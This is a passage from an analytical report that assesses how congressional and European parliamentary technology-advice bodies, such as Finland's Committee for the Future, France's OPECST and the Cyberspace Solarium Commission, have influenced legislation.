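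The dispute returned in 2026, when the House Appropriations Committee approved $611.9 million for GAO in May and a Senate draft in November included $860 million. Heller (2026), in *Legislative Branch bill would hold off on GAO cuts*, reported that Congress had until 11 December to agree on funding. The agency also had no permanent head, and Heckman (2026), in *Trump's pick to run GAO faces confirmation hurdles in lame-duck Congress*, described trouble for the president's nominee. A small team inside a large agency can lose its budget in disputes like these, which had nothing to do with the quality of the technology reports.

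### Attempts to bring the office back

In 2019 the House passed a spending bill with $6 million to revive the old office, but the final law provided nothing. The $6 million was modest compared with the office's peak budget, which Graves and Schuman estimate at about $37 million in 2019 prices.

At the December 2019 hearing, only a few members seemed committed to a full revival of the office. Frank Lucas, the senior Republican on the House Science Committee, recalled that many in the party had thought it duplicated the work of other agencies. That objection had become stronger since 1995 because GAO had begun doing technology assessments. The National Academy of Public Administration did not evaluate reopening the office in its study, and gave GAO's growing role as the reason. Michael McCord, who co-wrote the study, told the hearing that another reason was Congress's repeated failure to agree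 on a revival. Casten questioned whether the study should have considered the politics at all. His criticism is reasonable, because Congress had asked what it needed and the study's answer was based partly on what Congress seemed willing to approve.

Graves and Schuman propose that GAO assess technologies that involve federal programmes and spending, while a small new office looks further ahead. They also want the new office to be more accessible to ordinary members.

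The latest attempt is a bill to create a Congressional Office of Technology, which five House members introduced on 29 October 2026. Four are Democrats, led by Mark Takano of California, and the fifth is Jay Obernolte, a California Republican. The office would have to answer questions within two weeks and could borrow scientists from universities or industry for up to a year (Will, 2026, *Another bipartisan push to reboot Congress' tech expertise office is underway*). The bill specifies no funding, and it was introduced so late in the session that it will almost certainly lapse when the new Congress meets in January 2027.

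Erica Goldman, in the Federation of American Scientists' *Demand is the Hard Part* (2026), supports a revival but argues that the old office closed because too few members ever used it. Goldman thinks the office earned credibility and legitimacy but never salience. That fits the events of 1995, although the committees that used it most would probably disagree about salience. The two-week deadline should help with demand, but it would also make the new office look more like the Congressional Research Service and GAO's consultation service, which would make the charge of duplication harder to answer.

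### The Cyberspace Solarium Commission

Congress has had quicker results from temporary commissions, which deliver one large set of recommendations and then close. Because they have no future budget to protect, they can press unwelcome policies more freely than a permanent office can.

The defence authorisation act that Congress passed in 2018 created two temporary commissions, one on cyberattacks and one on AI. Congress passes such an act every year, and members of both parties are reluctant to block it, so sponsors try to attach measures that would probably never get a vote alone. Both commissions wrote their advice with this in mind.

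The Cyberspace Solarium Commission took its name from a 1953 exercise in which President Eisenhower had rival teams argue for different Cold War strategies. It had 14 members: four sitting legislators, four senior officials from the executive branch and six outsiders. Senator Angus King, an independent, and Representative Mike Gallagher, a Republican, co-chaired it. King, Gallagher and a third legislator, the Democrat Jim Langevin, also sat on the committees that write the defence bill.

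The commission published its report in March 2020 with 82 recommendations, and its staff turned many of them into draft bill text. Committees could copy this text into a bill, which saved months of work and reduced misunderstanding. The next defence act included about 25 of the recommendations. The best known created the post of National Cyber Director in the White House to coordinate the agencies that deal with cyberattacks. President Trump vetoed the act for reasons unrelated to the cyber provisions, and Congress overrode the veto. The first director, Chris Inglis, had been a member of the commission.

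This is direct use, and it is better documented than any use of the Office of Technology Assessment's work. It is harder to say how much the commission's advice added. Langevin had tried to create a similar White House post in 2010, so the idea was a decade old. The legislators on the commission did not need its report to persuade them, and Congress set up the commission because it already wanted to act on cyberattacks. The commission probably added agreement between the parties, finished legislative text and good timing, which may have been enough to turn a stalled idea into law.

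CSC 2.0, a project that continues the commission's work, publishes a yearly count of how many recommendations the government has carried out. It belongs to the Foundation for Defense of Democracies, a Washington think tank. The count for 2025 appears in Ma (2025), *2025 Annual Report on Implementation*:

| Status of the 82 recommendations in 2025 | Share |
|---|---|
| Fully implemented | about 35% |
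| Nearing implementation | 34% |
| On track | 17% |

A year earlier the fully implemented share had been 48 percent, according to Decipher's *US Facing 'Unprecedented Setback' in Cyber Policy Priorities* (2025). The number of fully implemented recommendations fell from about 39 to about 29, the first substantial reversal since the counts began. Nextgov's *US cyber policy goals have regressed during Trump 2.0 in 'unprecedented setback'* (2025) links the fall to the administration's cuts to the federal cyber workforce. CSC 2.0 urged the government to restore staff and money to the Cybersecurity and Infrastructure Security Agency, which helps protect civilian networks.

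The commission's successors have an obvious interest in a high score, which makes the fall in 2025 more believable. But they also have a reason to alarm Congress, because they want it to reverse the cuts. More fundamentally, the percentages measure whether the government has done what the commission recommended, whatever the reason. They also give a small administrative change the same weight as a new White House office. The text of the defence act is better evidence of the commission's influence than any of these figures.

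The reversal matters more for judging this kind of body. Congress can create a post or a programme by law, but the programme still needs staff, money and officials who want it to work. An administration can take these away without a change in the law. A dissolved commission can do little about that, and its successor in a think tank can only publish the lower score.

### The National Security Commission on Artificial Intelligence

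The AI commission worked from 2018 to 2021 and had no sitting legislators among its 15 members. Leaders of congressional committees chose 12 of them, and the secretaries of defence and commerce chose the other three. Eric Schmidt, the former chief executive of Google, chaired it, and Robert Work, a former deputy secretary of defence, was vice-chairman. The other members included senior executives from Amazon, Google, Microsoft and Oracle.

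The commission sent Congress batches of recommendations during 2020, while the committees were writing that year's defence bill. One proposal was to raise the standing of the Pentagon's AI centre, and the resulting act had the centre report to the deputy secretary of defence. The final report, published in March 2021, was more than 700 pages long and also contained draft legislation.

Congress was more willing to reorganise offices than to spend as much as the commission wanted. The commission called for non-defence spending on AI research to reach $32 billion a year by 2026, and the government has stayed far below that. A single adoption rate would hide this difference because it would count a new reporting line and a $32 billion budget equally.

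The same defence act also set up a task force to plan a national research resource that would give academics access to computing power and data for AI. The commission had backed the idea, but so had Stanford University researchers and several members of Congress with a bill of their own. The commission may have helped the proposal pass, but Congress might well have created the task force anyway.

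Critics objected that the commission's members stood to gain from its advice. The four companies with executives on the commission all sold cloud computing, and the report urged the government to buy and use much more AI. Schmidt also held investments in AI companies while chairing the commission. Privacy campaigners sued over its closed meetings, and in 2020 a federal judge ruled that it had to follow the law requiring advisory committees to operate openly.

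The commission's defenders reply that in 2018 few people outside these companies knew how to build large AI systems, so a panel without them would have known less. Members had to disclose their finances to the government, and Congress could reject anything they proposed. The commission also recommended tighter controls on exports of chip-making equipment, which would cost some American firms sales.

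This reply justifies having industry members, but not so many of them, or an investor as chair. The export controls are also weak evidence of independence, because they would mainly hurt equipment makers, not the cloud companies. Disclosure that the public cannot see does little to reassure a sceptic. The Office of Technology Assessment also consulted interested parties, but its own staff wrote the reports. On the AI commission, people with a financial interest approved the recommendations, some of which reached Congress already drafted as legislation.

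## Finland's Committee for the Future

The Office of Technology Assessment closed partly because few ordinary members of Congress had a stake in it. Finland's parliament, the Eduskunta, avoided that weakness by giving the work to legislators. Its Committee for the Future consists of 17 members of parliament who study long-term change, question experts and tell the government what to prepare for. The members vote on laws in parliament, but the committee can only advise and normally handles no bills.

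### Origins

In *The Model for Parliaments in the Future*, Arter (2000) credits the committee mainly to two academics from Helsinki's University of Technology who had gone into politics, the Green Eero Paloheimo and the conservative Martti Tiuri. Paloheimo, elected in 1987, thought politics was too short-sighted and spent five years canvassing almost every colleague in person. In 1992, during Finland's worst recession, 167 of the 200 members signed his bill requiring each new government to present its long-term plans to parliament.

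The bill would have changed the constitution, and parliament's constitutional committee rejected it, partly because a government could hardly be obliged to plan for a time when it would no longer be in office. Tiuri then proposed a milder text calling for a report on the future at least once in each four-year electoral term, and parliament passed it by 96 votes to 54. When the first report arrived in 1993, parliament set up a temporary committee to respond to it.

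Reluctance in the civil service delayed the committee's return after the 1995 election until 1996, when it was also given the task of technology assessment. In December 1999 parliament voted 96 to 73 to make it permanent, against the wishes of the constitutional committee and several party leaders. Opponents argued that every committee should think about the future, and that a committee with no bills or budgets to examine was not doing a committee's job. Supporters replied that nobody would take a temporary committee seriously, and that this one had a strong reputation abroad. Kyösti Karjula, a Centre Party member, argued on principle that civil servants already prepared most of the bills that committees dealt with and should not also be the only ones thinking about the future.

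### Seventeen legislators and a small budget

The committee has four staff and a research budget of about 70,000 euros a year, according to Koskimaa and Raunio's *Encouraging a longer time horizon* (2020). This budget is a fraction of what the American office spent on a single study, so the committee relies on outside experts. For a report on AI, it asked 15 experts to each write a short article that laymen could follow, as the committee's adviser Maria Höyssä explained in Rathenau Instituut's *Our foreign partners (6)*.

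The committee's members choose all their subjects except the theme of the government's report, a freedom the American office's staff never had. They often hear experts for more than six months before settling on a work plan for the electoral term.

The committee has little involvement in lawmaking. Between 2000 and 2018 it sent 82 statements to other committees, and only one dealt with legislation. Its members prefer it that way because Finnish parties keep strict discipline over bills, whereas a discussion of genetics or the welfare state in 2030 commits nobody to anything, so members can argue across party lines. They still disagree at times. While drafting their first report in 1994, they split evenly over whether Finnish aid should support family planning abroad and tossed a coin to decide.

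### The exchange with the government

The committee's main formal task is to draft parliament's answer to the government's report on the future. The prime minister's office and the ministries write the report, and the committee hears experts on it and proposes resolutions. Once the full parliament adopts the resolutions, they become instructions to the government, which must explain in its annual report what it has done about each one. A resolution stays open, even after an election, until the committee agrees to close it.

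This is a more persistent duty to respond than governments owe most advisory bodies. Höyssä called the resolutions the committee's "most powerful weapon". But a report of this type cannot lead to a vote of confidence, so a government that does little about a resolution risks only awkward questions. Koskimaa and Raunio describe the resolutions as general guidelines at best.

The latest round began in autumn 2025, when Petteri Orpo's government submitted the first part of its report. The 169-page *Government Report on the Future*, prepared jointly by all the ministries, contains four scenarios for 2045: a world of cooperation, a world of technology giants, a world of rival blocs and a world that is breaking down. The ministries also considered "wild cards", surprising events such as the break-up of Russia or the end of the World Wide Web.

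Parliament invited 16 other committees to comment, and seven did. The Committee for the Future first asked experts how good the report was, then chose seven themes of its own, including the threats and opportunities of AI, and held more hearings in spring 2026. The committee (Tulevaisuusvaliokunta in Finnish) responded on 22 April 2026 with *Valtioneuvoston tulevaisuusselonteon ensimmäinen osa Strateginen toimintaympäristöanalyysi sekä skenaarioita vuoteen 2045*.

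The experts thought the report was careful and systematic. They also complained that it gave no probabilities, which makes it hard for ministers to set priorities, and that it paid little attention to changes inside Finland, such as ageing and the low birth rate. More damagingly, several ministries told the committee that they produce plenty of foresight but that nothing systematically connects it to budgets or spending cuts. Their claim is believable because they were describing the limits of their own work.

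On 27 May 2026 parliament adopted the committee's eight resolutions, which appear in its formal letter to the government, *Valtioneuvoston tulevaisuusselonteon ensimmäinen osa Strateginen toimintaympäristöanalyysi sekä skenaarioita vuoteen 2045* (Eduskunta, 2026). Most are too general to test. For example, almost any government could claim to have done what parliament told the government to do in two of them, which was to prepare better for changes brought by AI and for continuous crises in general, and to promote the participation of children and young people.

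Two resolutions are more specific. One would reverse the order of the report's two parts. The first part, which sets out broad scenarios, now comes in the middle of the electoral term. The second, which proposes measures on a single theme, comes near the end, when the government has little time left to act. Parliament wants the scenarios about a year before each election, so that parties can use them in their manifestos and coalition talks, and the measures at the start of the next term. In the other resolution, parliament tells the government to advance a law on responsibility to future generations.

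According to the minutes of the debate, Eduskunta's *Framtidsredogörelse, del 1 Strategisk omvärldsanalys och scenarier för 2045* (2026), Orpo supported the new order and said that such a paper would have been very valuable when he was leading coalition talks. He was more cautious about the law, calling it at least worth investigating and suggesting a study as the first step. The committee's vice-chairman, Timo Harakka, said that all the parties on the committee were drafting a bill of their own. An expert group at the education ministry also recommended such a law that spring, so the committee would share the credit if Finland passed one.

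The best evidence that resolutions can work comes from earlier rounds. In its reply to Juha Sipilä's government (2015 to 2019), the committee asked for the ministries to play a larger part in the next report. According to Höyssä, the prime minister's office had written the report alone until then. All the ministries prepared the 2025 report together, and its abstract cites parliament's resolutions as the reason for its approach. But the prime minister's office had been coordinating the ministries' foresight since 2007, so it was already moving in this direction. The change also concerns how the government studies the future, rather than its policy on areas such as energy or schools.

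### Humanoid robots and other technology studies

The committee puts most of its effort into its own projects, and it published 76 reports between 2000 and 2018. Its 2025 study *Humanoid robots from now to 2040's*, listed on the Parliament of Finland's *Committee for the Future* page, forecasts that robots able to converse with people and learn by themselves will begin to spread beyond manufacturing within five to ten years and eventually transform society.

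The researchers used AI to help apply the Radical Technology Inquirer method. The committee has used this method since 2013 to rank about a hundred emerging technologies by how much they could change society over the following 20 years. Open data and big data ranked first in 2013, and neural networks and deep learning had moved into first place by 2018. The committee announced worldwide broadband, AI systems made up of cooperating agents, and trustworthy AI as the top three for the 2026 edition.

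The 2018 ranking looks good in hindsight because it came several years before chatbots reached the general public, although deep learning was already a leading field of computer science in 2018. The account of this success also comes from the committee itself. A fair test would score all hundred technologies on each list. The robot forecast cannot be judged until the 2030s.

A forecast can also be accurate without changing policy. The 2026 resolution on AI does not mention robots or name any measures. Koskimaa and Raunio's interviewees said that the committee's reports rarely get much attention in parliament because they are long and few members have time for them. Readers of the newest edition are meant to load the material into an AI system and ask it questions, according to *Societal transformations 2026–2045* on the website of EPTA, the European network of parliamentary technology assessment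 bodies. That could help busy legislators find the right page, but only if they already have a reason to consult the report.

### What members and officials say about its influence

Arter sent a questionnaire to all 17 members in January 2000, just after the vote on permanent status, and about 12 replied. He also interviewed ten present or past members, as well as officials and other legislators. Of those who answered the questionnaire, 73 percent thought the committee had been very or reasonably successful in bringing a long-term view into parliament's decisions, and nearly 82 percent thought the same of its efforts to start public debate. These percentages probably represent eight and nine people out of 11, all of whom were judging their own work.

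Half the committee's members thought their colleagues saw it as low in status, and none thought they saw it as high. One new member of parliament recalled being warned off it as "a bit of a hoo-ha committee". A senior parliamentary official praised its reports but said it had no direct effect on everyday legislation. Arter thought it impossible to credit the committee with any shift towards long-term thinking, because the Greens had joined the government in 1995 and ministries had to write their own long-range strategies. He called it an agenda-setting committee.

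Twenty years later Koskimaa and Raunio asked whether the committee had become an established institution. They analysed its documents and interviewed 14 people in spring 2019: six current or former members and chairs, seven senior parliamentary figures and one official from the prime minister's office. They found that its place was secure and its influence mostly indirect. They argue persuasively that nobody gains by abolishing the committee because it threatens no minister, party or rival committee, and they suggest that one could see it as a "harmless sideshow". Cruz-Castro and Sanz-Menéndez saw the same trade-off between survival and influence in other European parliaments.

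There is some evidence of direct use. Interviewees named reports on welfare reform, digital education and population whose ideas later appeared in government programmes, the policy agreements that Finnish coalitions sign when they take office. EPTA's *Comparative Table of Parliamentary TA Institutions* (2013) states that the government took a report on the information society, *A Caring, Encouraging and Creative Finland*, into its programme almost complete with its name. A borrowed title is much better evidence than a shared theme, but this entry reads like the committee's own account of itself.

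### Three ways it could affect policy

In a later article, *Political Institutions and Long-Term Policymaking* (European Journal of Risk Regulation, 2024), Koskimaa and Raunio looked for ways such a committee might influence policy, but did not try to measure the effects. They drew on 18 interviews from 2019 to 2021, again mostly with people in or close to the committee.

One mechanism is a wider and more durable network of people who study the future. Researchers, companies and campaign groups can work with the committee without taking sides between government and opposition, and their ideas then reach ministries as well as legislators. Because the committee is permanent, they also have a reason to keep investing in the work. One interviewee contrasted this with Sweden, where new governments have usually stopped their predecessors' foresight projects, but the comparison rests on that remark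 alone. Finland also had a futures research society from 1980, 13 years before the committee existed, so the network may have produced the committee as much as the other way round.

Another mechanism is transparency and accountability. The government has to publish its view of the future and defend it before legislators, so it has to take more care over it, and the opposition can raise what the government left out. This mechanism has the firmest evidence of the three, because the committee asked for more work by the ministries and a change followed. Without the committee's pressure, according to the paper, the Finnish foresight system would probably be less coherent and less open.

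The remaining mechanism is public participation, which may make long-term policy more legitimate. Most Finnish committees meet in secret and show little interest in hearing from citizens. The Committee for the Future ran an online consultation on an off-road traffic law in 2013 and later combined online participation with expert hearings for a report on the welfare state. Both were unusual for the parliament, but they show only that people took part. Preparation of the 2025 government report included 40 public dialogues, but the experts who reviewed it could not tell what effect the dialogues had on the scenarios, which suggests that such efforts can easily have no effect.

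Koskimaa and Raunio themselves call the committee's direct effects on policy "selective at best" and say they are hard to separate from those of the wider foresight network. All three mechanisms improve the supply of ideas about the future, but none gives a minister a reason to choose a policy whose benefits will arrive after the next election.

### Does it educate future ministers?

The committee's admirers often answer that its former members are its most important product. Four of the six prime ministers appointed between 2000 and the 2020 study had served on it. Jyrki Katainen chaired it from 2003 to 2007 and was prime minister from 2011 to 2014, when his cabinet included at least two of his former committee colleagues. Sipilä joined the committee in 2011 and became prime minister in 2015.

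Four of the six prime ministers had sat on the committee, which is more than chance would produce. Seventeen of parliament's 200 members sit on it at a time. If parties chose them at random, someone who had served three terms would have slightly less than a one in four chance of having been a member, and one or two of the six prime ministers would have been members. The committee may simply appeal to politicians who were going to rise anyway. About two thirds of the members in Arter's survey had actively sought their seats, and the EPTA entry lists ambitious "rising stars" among the people the committee attracts. Katainen became his party's leader while he was still chairing the committee.

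Whether membership changed what they did in office matters more. Katainen said at the committee's 25th anniversary that his time there had "significantly affected my political priorities", and one of the interviewees confirmed it. Koskimaa and Raunio add that Sipilä, as prime minister, started policies on themes he had worked on in the committee. But speakers at an anniversary are likely to praise the committee, and Sipilä may have chosen those themes because he already cared about them. It would help to know what both men thought before they joined, or whether ministers who had been members made more long-term decisions than other ministers, a comparison neither study makes.

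Still, this is the sort of effect that Weiss called conceptual, and the committee is a favourable setting for it. Members work with the material for years. In Arter's survey, they spent an average of about six hours a week on it, and two thirds said they had gained expertise. They take what they learn into the other committees they sit on. This learning is probably real, but its influence is almost impossible to trace in any particular decision.

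### Reputation at home and abroad

Harakka told parliament in May 2026 that his vice-chairmanship of this committee attracts more interest when he travels than any of his other titles. Orpo said he had encountered the same interest. The European Commission cited the committee as an example in its 2026 strategy on fairness between generations, and the OECD has praised its technology reports. Members have also promoted the committee abroad, making 39 foreign trips in seven of the years between 2010 and 2017.

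The committee gets less attention at home. The EPTA entry describes it as "not one of the most desired" after an election, and Koskimaa and Raunio report that its publicity is low. They think its reports have more readers in the ministries than in parliament, which matters because ministries draft most policy. Other committees have also begun to ask for its opinion more often. For example, the Finnish committee for European affairs requested a statement from it when the European Commission proposed new rules on AI and digital technology.

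The objection that foreigners admire the committee more than Finns listen to it is therefore mostly right about specific policies, but less so about how the government plans. Koskimaa and Raunio found that praise from abroad strengthens the committee's standing in parliament. This praise helps the committee survive, but gives ministers no reason to follow its advice.

By the start of 2024, seven other parliaments had a committee for the future, nearly all modelled on Finland's. They were in Austria, Brazil, Chile, Iceland, Lithuania, the Philippines and Uruguay. Estonia and South Korea instead set up research institutes that involve legislators in foresight. Scotland's parliament created a futures forum in 2005 that brings members together with outside experts. Koskimaa and Raunio, however, regard only Finland's committee as firmly established, and they say research has largely left open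 what effect such bodies have on policy.

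## Technology assessment offices inside European parliaments

Finland gave a committee of legislators a very broad brief to study the future. Other European parliaments mostly wanted answers to narrower questions, such as what to do with nuclear waste, and set up technology assessment offices to provide them. These offices formed the EPTA network in 1990. TAB's *Parliamentary Technology Assessment in Europe*, a survey in which each office describes itself, lists 14 full members and four associates, including GAO from the United States, as of 2012. Lars Klüver, director of the Danish Board of Technology, told members of the European Parliament in 2015 that the influence of such work on legislation varies greatly between countries (Kuljanic and Cagol, *Improving policy-making through Technology Assessment*, 2015).

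### Who requests the studies and who writes them

In France, legislators write the reports themselves. The French office, OPECST, dates from 1983 and consists of 18 deputies and 18 senators. A committee or the governing bureau of either house can send it a subject, and a party leader, 60 deputies or 40 senators can ask the bureau to do so. The office then appoints one or two of its members as rapporteurs, who hold the hearings, write the report and draft recommendations. Parotte and Delvenne (2018), in *Co-Produced Legitimacies*, consider this unique, because staff or contractors do the work in other parliaments. French rapporteurs also have unusual rights to investigate any state agency and to see any document that does not concern military matters or state security.

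The Karlsruhe Institute of Technology has run the German Bundestag's technology assessment office, TAB, since 1990, for most of that time on five-year contracts. Any committee can propose a subject, and so can the party groups on the research committee. A panel with one member from each party discusses the proposals with TAB's director and agrees on a list, and a third of the research committee can block a subject. These rules give the opposition some control over the agenda. TAB's director has sole responsibility for the scientific content.

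In Britain, staff of the Parliamentary Office of Science and Technology (POST) and visiting doctoral students write four-page briefings called POSTnotes. A board of MPs, peers and outside experts approves the subjects. In the European Parliament, a panel of members called STOA chooses subjects, often ones suggested by committees, and pays outside researchers to write most of the studies.

| Parliament | Time needed | What parliament must do with the result |
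|---|---|---|
| France | Seven months for the nuclear waste report described below | Members of the office vote on publication |
| Germany | Often about two years for a full study | The research committee must approve the report |
| United Kingdom | About three months for a briefing | Nothing |
| European Parliament | Depends on the contract | Nothing |

None of these parliaments requires the relevant policy committee to debate a finished study, and none of the governments has a general duty to respond to one.

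### Christian Bataille's report on nuclear waste

In the late 1980s the French nuclear waste agency, ANDRA, began surveying four districts, each with a different kind of rock, for a place to bury the waste that stays dangerous longest. It did not consult the people who lived there, and they objected strongly. The industry minister Dominique Strauss-Kahn later said that researchers met pitchforks more often than roses. In February 1990 the government of Michel Rocard suspended the work for a year, and parliament's technology assessment office took on a study, as Rocard wanted.

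The rapporteur was Christian Bataille, a Socialist deputy from a district with no nuclear plants. Parotte (2019), in *OPECST et le nucléaire*, explains that neither he nor parliament had a record on nuclear waste, which made them look neutral. Bataille said that the French executive must be desperate when it turns to the legislature to solve a problem.

Bataille brought ANDRA's critics, local politicians, scientists and the nuclear industry together in public hearings, and delivered his report in December 1990. Until then, the programme had considered only burial. He proposed research on two alternatives: storing the waste long-term at the surface, and separating out the longest-lived elements and transmuting them into elements that decay sooner. He also recommended building several underground laboratories to study the rock, without deciding in advance that any of them would become a burial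 site. Under his proposals, independent experts would review the research, ANDRA would become independent, local people would have a permanent information committee, and Parliament would have a larger part in the decisions.

### How much of the law came from the report

Parliament passed the law, still known as the Bataille law, on 30 December 1991. Parotte, who studied the office's reports and interviewed about 30 people, found that the law contained all the report's recommendations. In its own entry in the EPTA network's database, *Management of high activity nuclear wastes*, the office wrote that it contained "practically all" of them. The drafting history is a better guide to the report's influence.

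The government introduced the bill. When Strauss-Kahn presented it in June 1991, he told deputies that they owed most of the work on the question to the office and to Bataille's report, according to the Assemblée nationale's *Compte rendu intégral* (1991). He was flattering people whose votes he needed. He also said the office had urged the government to bring a bill, when ministers could have settled much of the matter by decree. This is more useful evidence than the flattery, because some deputies were attacking him for bringing a bill.

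Parliament also changed the bill. The Senate committee's report, *Rapport fait au nom de la commission des Affaires économiques* (Revol, 1991), lists the articles that the National Assembly had added, including those on ANDRA's independence and the local information committee, both of which Bataille had recommended. Bataille was by then the Assembly committee's rapporteur on the bill, so he was well placed to restore whatever the government had left out. However, Strauss-Kahn had already promised to make ANDRA independent, so the Assembly may only have written his promise into the law.

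In October the bill still did not specify who would sit on the commission of independent experts. The final text, reproduced by Ineris (1991), a French institute for industrial safety, set the membership at 12, six of whom Parliament would appoint on the office's proposal. Under the law, the commission's reports also went to the office, which gave the office a permanent part in the policy.

Some of the law's content is older than the report. Two expert groups, led by the scientists Castaing and Goguel, had studied waste and burial sites during the 1980s. IN2P3's *The 1991 and 2006 Acts* describes the law as a follow-up to such studies, notably Castaing's. ANDRA already planned an underground laboratory, and the protests had made some change of approach unavoidable. Barthe's *Framing Nuclear waste as a political issue in France* (2009) argues that the issue became political partly because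 the technical options had become so narrow.

Without the report, France would probably still have studied burial, after some attempt to calm the protesters. The report mainly changed the procedure: a public law instead of a decree, outside review, a local committee and a promise that parliament would decide again within 15 years. This is direct use of advice, and the drafting record provides stronger evidence for it than exists for most of the American cases.

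It is less clear that the report widened the range of technical options. In the June debate, the opposition deputy Jean-Louis Masson predicted that burial would be chosen because it was the only option anyone would seriously study. Revol replied that, of about 10 billion francs for research, 40 percent would go to the underground laboratories and 60 percent to the alternatives.

The historian Leny Patinaux wrote a thesis on Cigéo, France's planned underground repository for radioactive waste, while employed by ANDRA, the national waste agency. In 2018 he testified under oath to a parliamentary inquiry that nobody at ANDRA or the atomic energy commission had ever considered the alternatives to burial to be real ones (Assemblée nationale, *Audition de M. Leny Patinaux, auteur d'une thèse sur Cigéo*, 2018). The commission studied surface storage, but never as a permanent solution. When parliament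 had to choose in 2006, burial looked like the only reasonable option. Patinaux thinks the 1991 law calmed the dispute by postponing the decision and handing it to scientists.

That reading is harsh, and Parotte reports some evidence against it. After the office complained in 1996 and 1998 that researchers were neglecting the alternatives, the atomic energy commission hired 60 people to study storage. But Masson's prediction came true, and France built only one of the several laboratories Bataille had wanted. A law that orders research on three options can't easily make the research agencies want more than one of them to succeed.

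### What repeated success did to the French office

Bataille was the office's rapporteur on nuclear waste ten times. The office's influence peaked in 2006, when parliament passed a second law on the subject. Two of the office's members, Claude Birraux and Henri Revol, proposed 109 amendments, and parliament adopted all of them. The law also required a national plan for radioactive waste, an idea from a 2000 report by the Green deputy Michèle Rivasi. Five years later, the European Union required its member states to have such plans too.

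In 2006 Parliament rejected only one of the office's main recommendations, to put the money for waste disposal under public control. The companies that produced the waste kept control of the money. A representative of the office and a former director of ANDRA told Parotte that this showed the limit of the office's power. In 2011 the office complained that ANDRA and the industry were settling costs in private. It repeated the complaint in 2014, saying that nobody seemed to have heard the earlier warning.

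Meanwhile the office lost the neutrality that had made it useful in 1990. In his 1998 report, Bataille openly defended nuclear power. In 2005 the office dropped its principle that the location of a laboratory should not determine the burial site, and proposed burying the waste near the laboratory at Bure in eastern France. Later rapporteurs included a senator from the same district. In 2016 members of the office sponsored a law that cleared the way for the project, without holding their usual hearings. Rivasi had been the only Green to serve as rapporteur on waste, and the office never asked her to serve again.

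Parotte concludes that the office came to look like a promoter of the project. Its influence and this loss of trust both arose because its members were legislators who stayed with the subject for decades. They knew it well and could amend bills themselves, but over time they also came to have a policy to defend.

The 1991 arrangements have lasted. A hearing record from the Assemblée nationale shows that the commission of independent experts presented its 20th report to the office in 2026. According to the Assemblée's record of another hearing in the same session, the safety authority considers ANDRA's application ready for a public inquiry. The burial site should begin partial operation around 2050.

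### The German study of a long power cut

TAB's best-known report did not lead to a comparable law. In *What happens during a blackout*, Petermann and colleagues (2011) examined the effects of a power cut lasting at least two weeks across several German states. They worked out how long each of the services people depend on could continue, including telephones, transport, water, food, hospitals and banking.

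The failures compound one another. Hospitals' emergency generators need fuel, which petrol stations cannot pump without electricity. Drivers and rescue services also run short of fuel, and with the telephones down they cannot easily coordinate the use of what remains. Within a week, medical care would largely break down even if the region used all its emergency capacity. The researchers concluded that the collapse of society as a whole could hardly be prevented.

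A legislature could do only part of what the study called for, because in Germany the states and local authorities handle most disaster relief and companies own much of the infrastructure. The readers best able to use the study were therefore emergency planners, who could check their own fuel stocks and radios against its scenario. The press also covered the study, and a year later Marc Elsberg's bestselling thriller *Blackout* brought a similar scenario to a wider audience.

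Much of this effect was conceptual. The TAB study gave people a clear picture of how one failure leads to others, where they might have imagined only two weeks without electric light. But German officials already knew of the danger. They had rehearsed a large power cut in a national exercise in 2004, and a snowstorm had left parts of the Münsterland region without electricity for days in 2005. To measure the study's own contribution, researchers would have to compare local emergency plans from before and after 2011 and look for details that came from it.

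The study also suits TAB's design, because an outside institute with scientists from several disciplines could spend a long time on a problem that belonged to no single ministry. That division of responsibility also meant that no committee had a bill ready.

### British briefings and the 2017 research on Parliament

POSTnotes contain no recommendations, so nobody can trace their influence by matching proposals to laws, as one can with Bataille's report. The best evidence about their influence comes from research on how people at Westminster use evidence of any kind.

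*The Role of Research in the UK Parliament* (Kenny, Rose et al., 2017) draws on interviews and surveys of MPs, peers and parliamentary staff. Participants counted statistics and think-tank reports as "research", as well as academic work. They were more likely to use research that came from a source they trusted, was quick to understand and arrived when the subject was under discussion. They used it to question ministers and to understand unfamiliar subjects, but also to support views they already held.

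A four-page POST briefing is neutral and short enough to read on the way to a debate, so it meets most of what members asked for. These findings also resemble the credibility and salience that Cash and colleagues describe. However, POST took part in this research, and asking MPs what makes them use evidence shows what they value, which may differ from what changes their minds. MPs are also unlikely to tell an interviewer that they prefer biased sources.

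POST's older figures have the same weakness. EPTA reports that more than 80 percent of 50 parliamentarians surveyed in 2009 had used POSTnotes more than once in the past year. That is about 40 people in a parliament of well over a thousand members, and keen readers were probably more willing to answer. About 220 MPs, roughly a third of the House of Commons, had asked to receive every briefing.

Select committees, which examine the work of government departments, are the most plausible route to influence. POST cites its briefing on rare earth metals, which informed an inquiry by the Commons science committee. A briefing like this can help members who know little chemistry ask a minister better questions, which is useful even if neither the minister's answer nor any later change in policy mentions it.

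### The European Parliament and the AI Act

The EU's AI Act, adopted in 2024, is a good test of STOA's influence because the panel had commissioned several studies of AI before the European Commission proposed the law in April 2021. One of them, *A governance framework for algorithmic accountability and transparency* (Koene et al., 2019), recommended that public bodies assess the likely effects of an automated decision system before using it, a proposal that also appears in the Act.

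The European Commission's 2021 draft of the AI Act put most duties on the companies that build AI systems and did not require the bodies that use them to assess the effects on people's fundamental rights. Members of the European Parliament added that requirement in 2023. Under the final law, public bodies and some companies must make this assessment before they use certain high-risk systems. The timing of the change and its origin in Parliament, which STOA advises, are consistent with STOA having influenced it.

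That is still not enough to credit the study, because a member could have taken the idea from elsewhere. The AI Now Institute, an American research group, had published a similar proposal in 2018, and Canada had already adopted such assessments for its federal government. Campaign groups and academics were also pressing members for them in 2023.

Other advice had a more direct route into the AI Act as a whole than STOA's did. The Commission drew on the 2019 ethics guidelines from its own AI expert group when planning legislation. STOA's studies probably helped some members follow a technical negotiation, but no provision of the Act can be attributed to the panel with confidence.

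### What the offices say about their own impact

The January 2017 version of the network's comparative table has a section in which each office describes its impact. STOA says that legislation seldom quotes studies and that it still aims to find an objective way to measure its effect. TAB says the same of German bills and adds that it is one voice among many. Austria's institute admits that it usually cannot establish a direct link between a project and a political decision.

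Most of the offices offer substitutes for evidence that they changed policy. TAB cites praise from members of parliament, the number of committees that discuss its reports, and demand for its work. In one round, members suggested nearly 70 subjects and TAB could take only 12. STOA reports that its panel grew from 15 members to 24. Norway's board reports that almost a million pupils have used its teaching material on internet privacy.

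These figures are evidence of demand for the offices' work, but not of its effect on decisions. High demand is unsurprising because members give up nothing by proposing a study, and a party may suggest a subject just to get it onto the agenda. The offices also depend on the parliaments that read these statements, which gives them a reason to look both useful and harmless.

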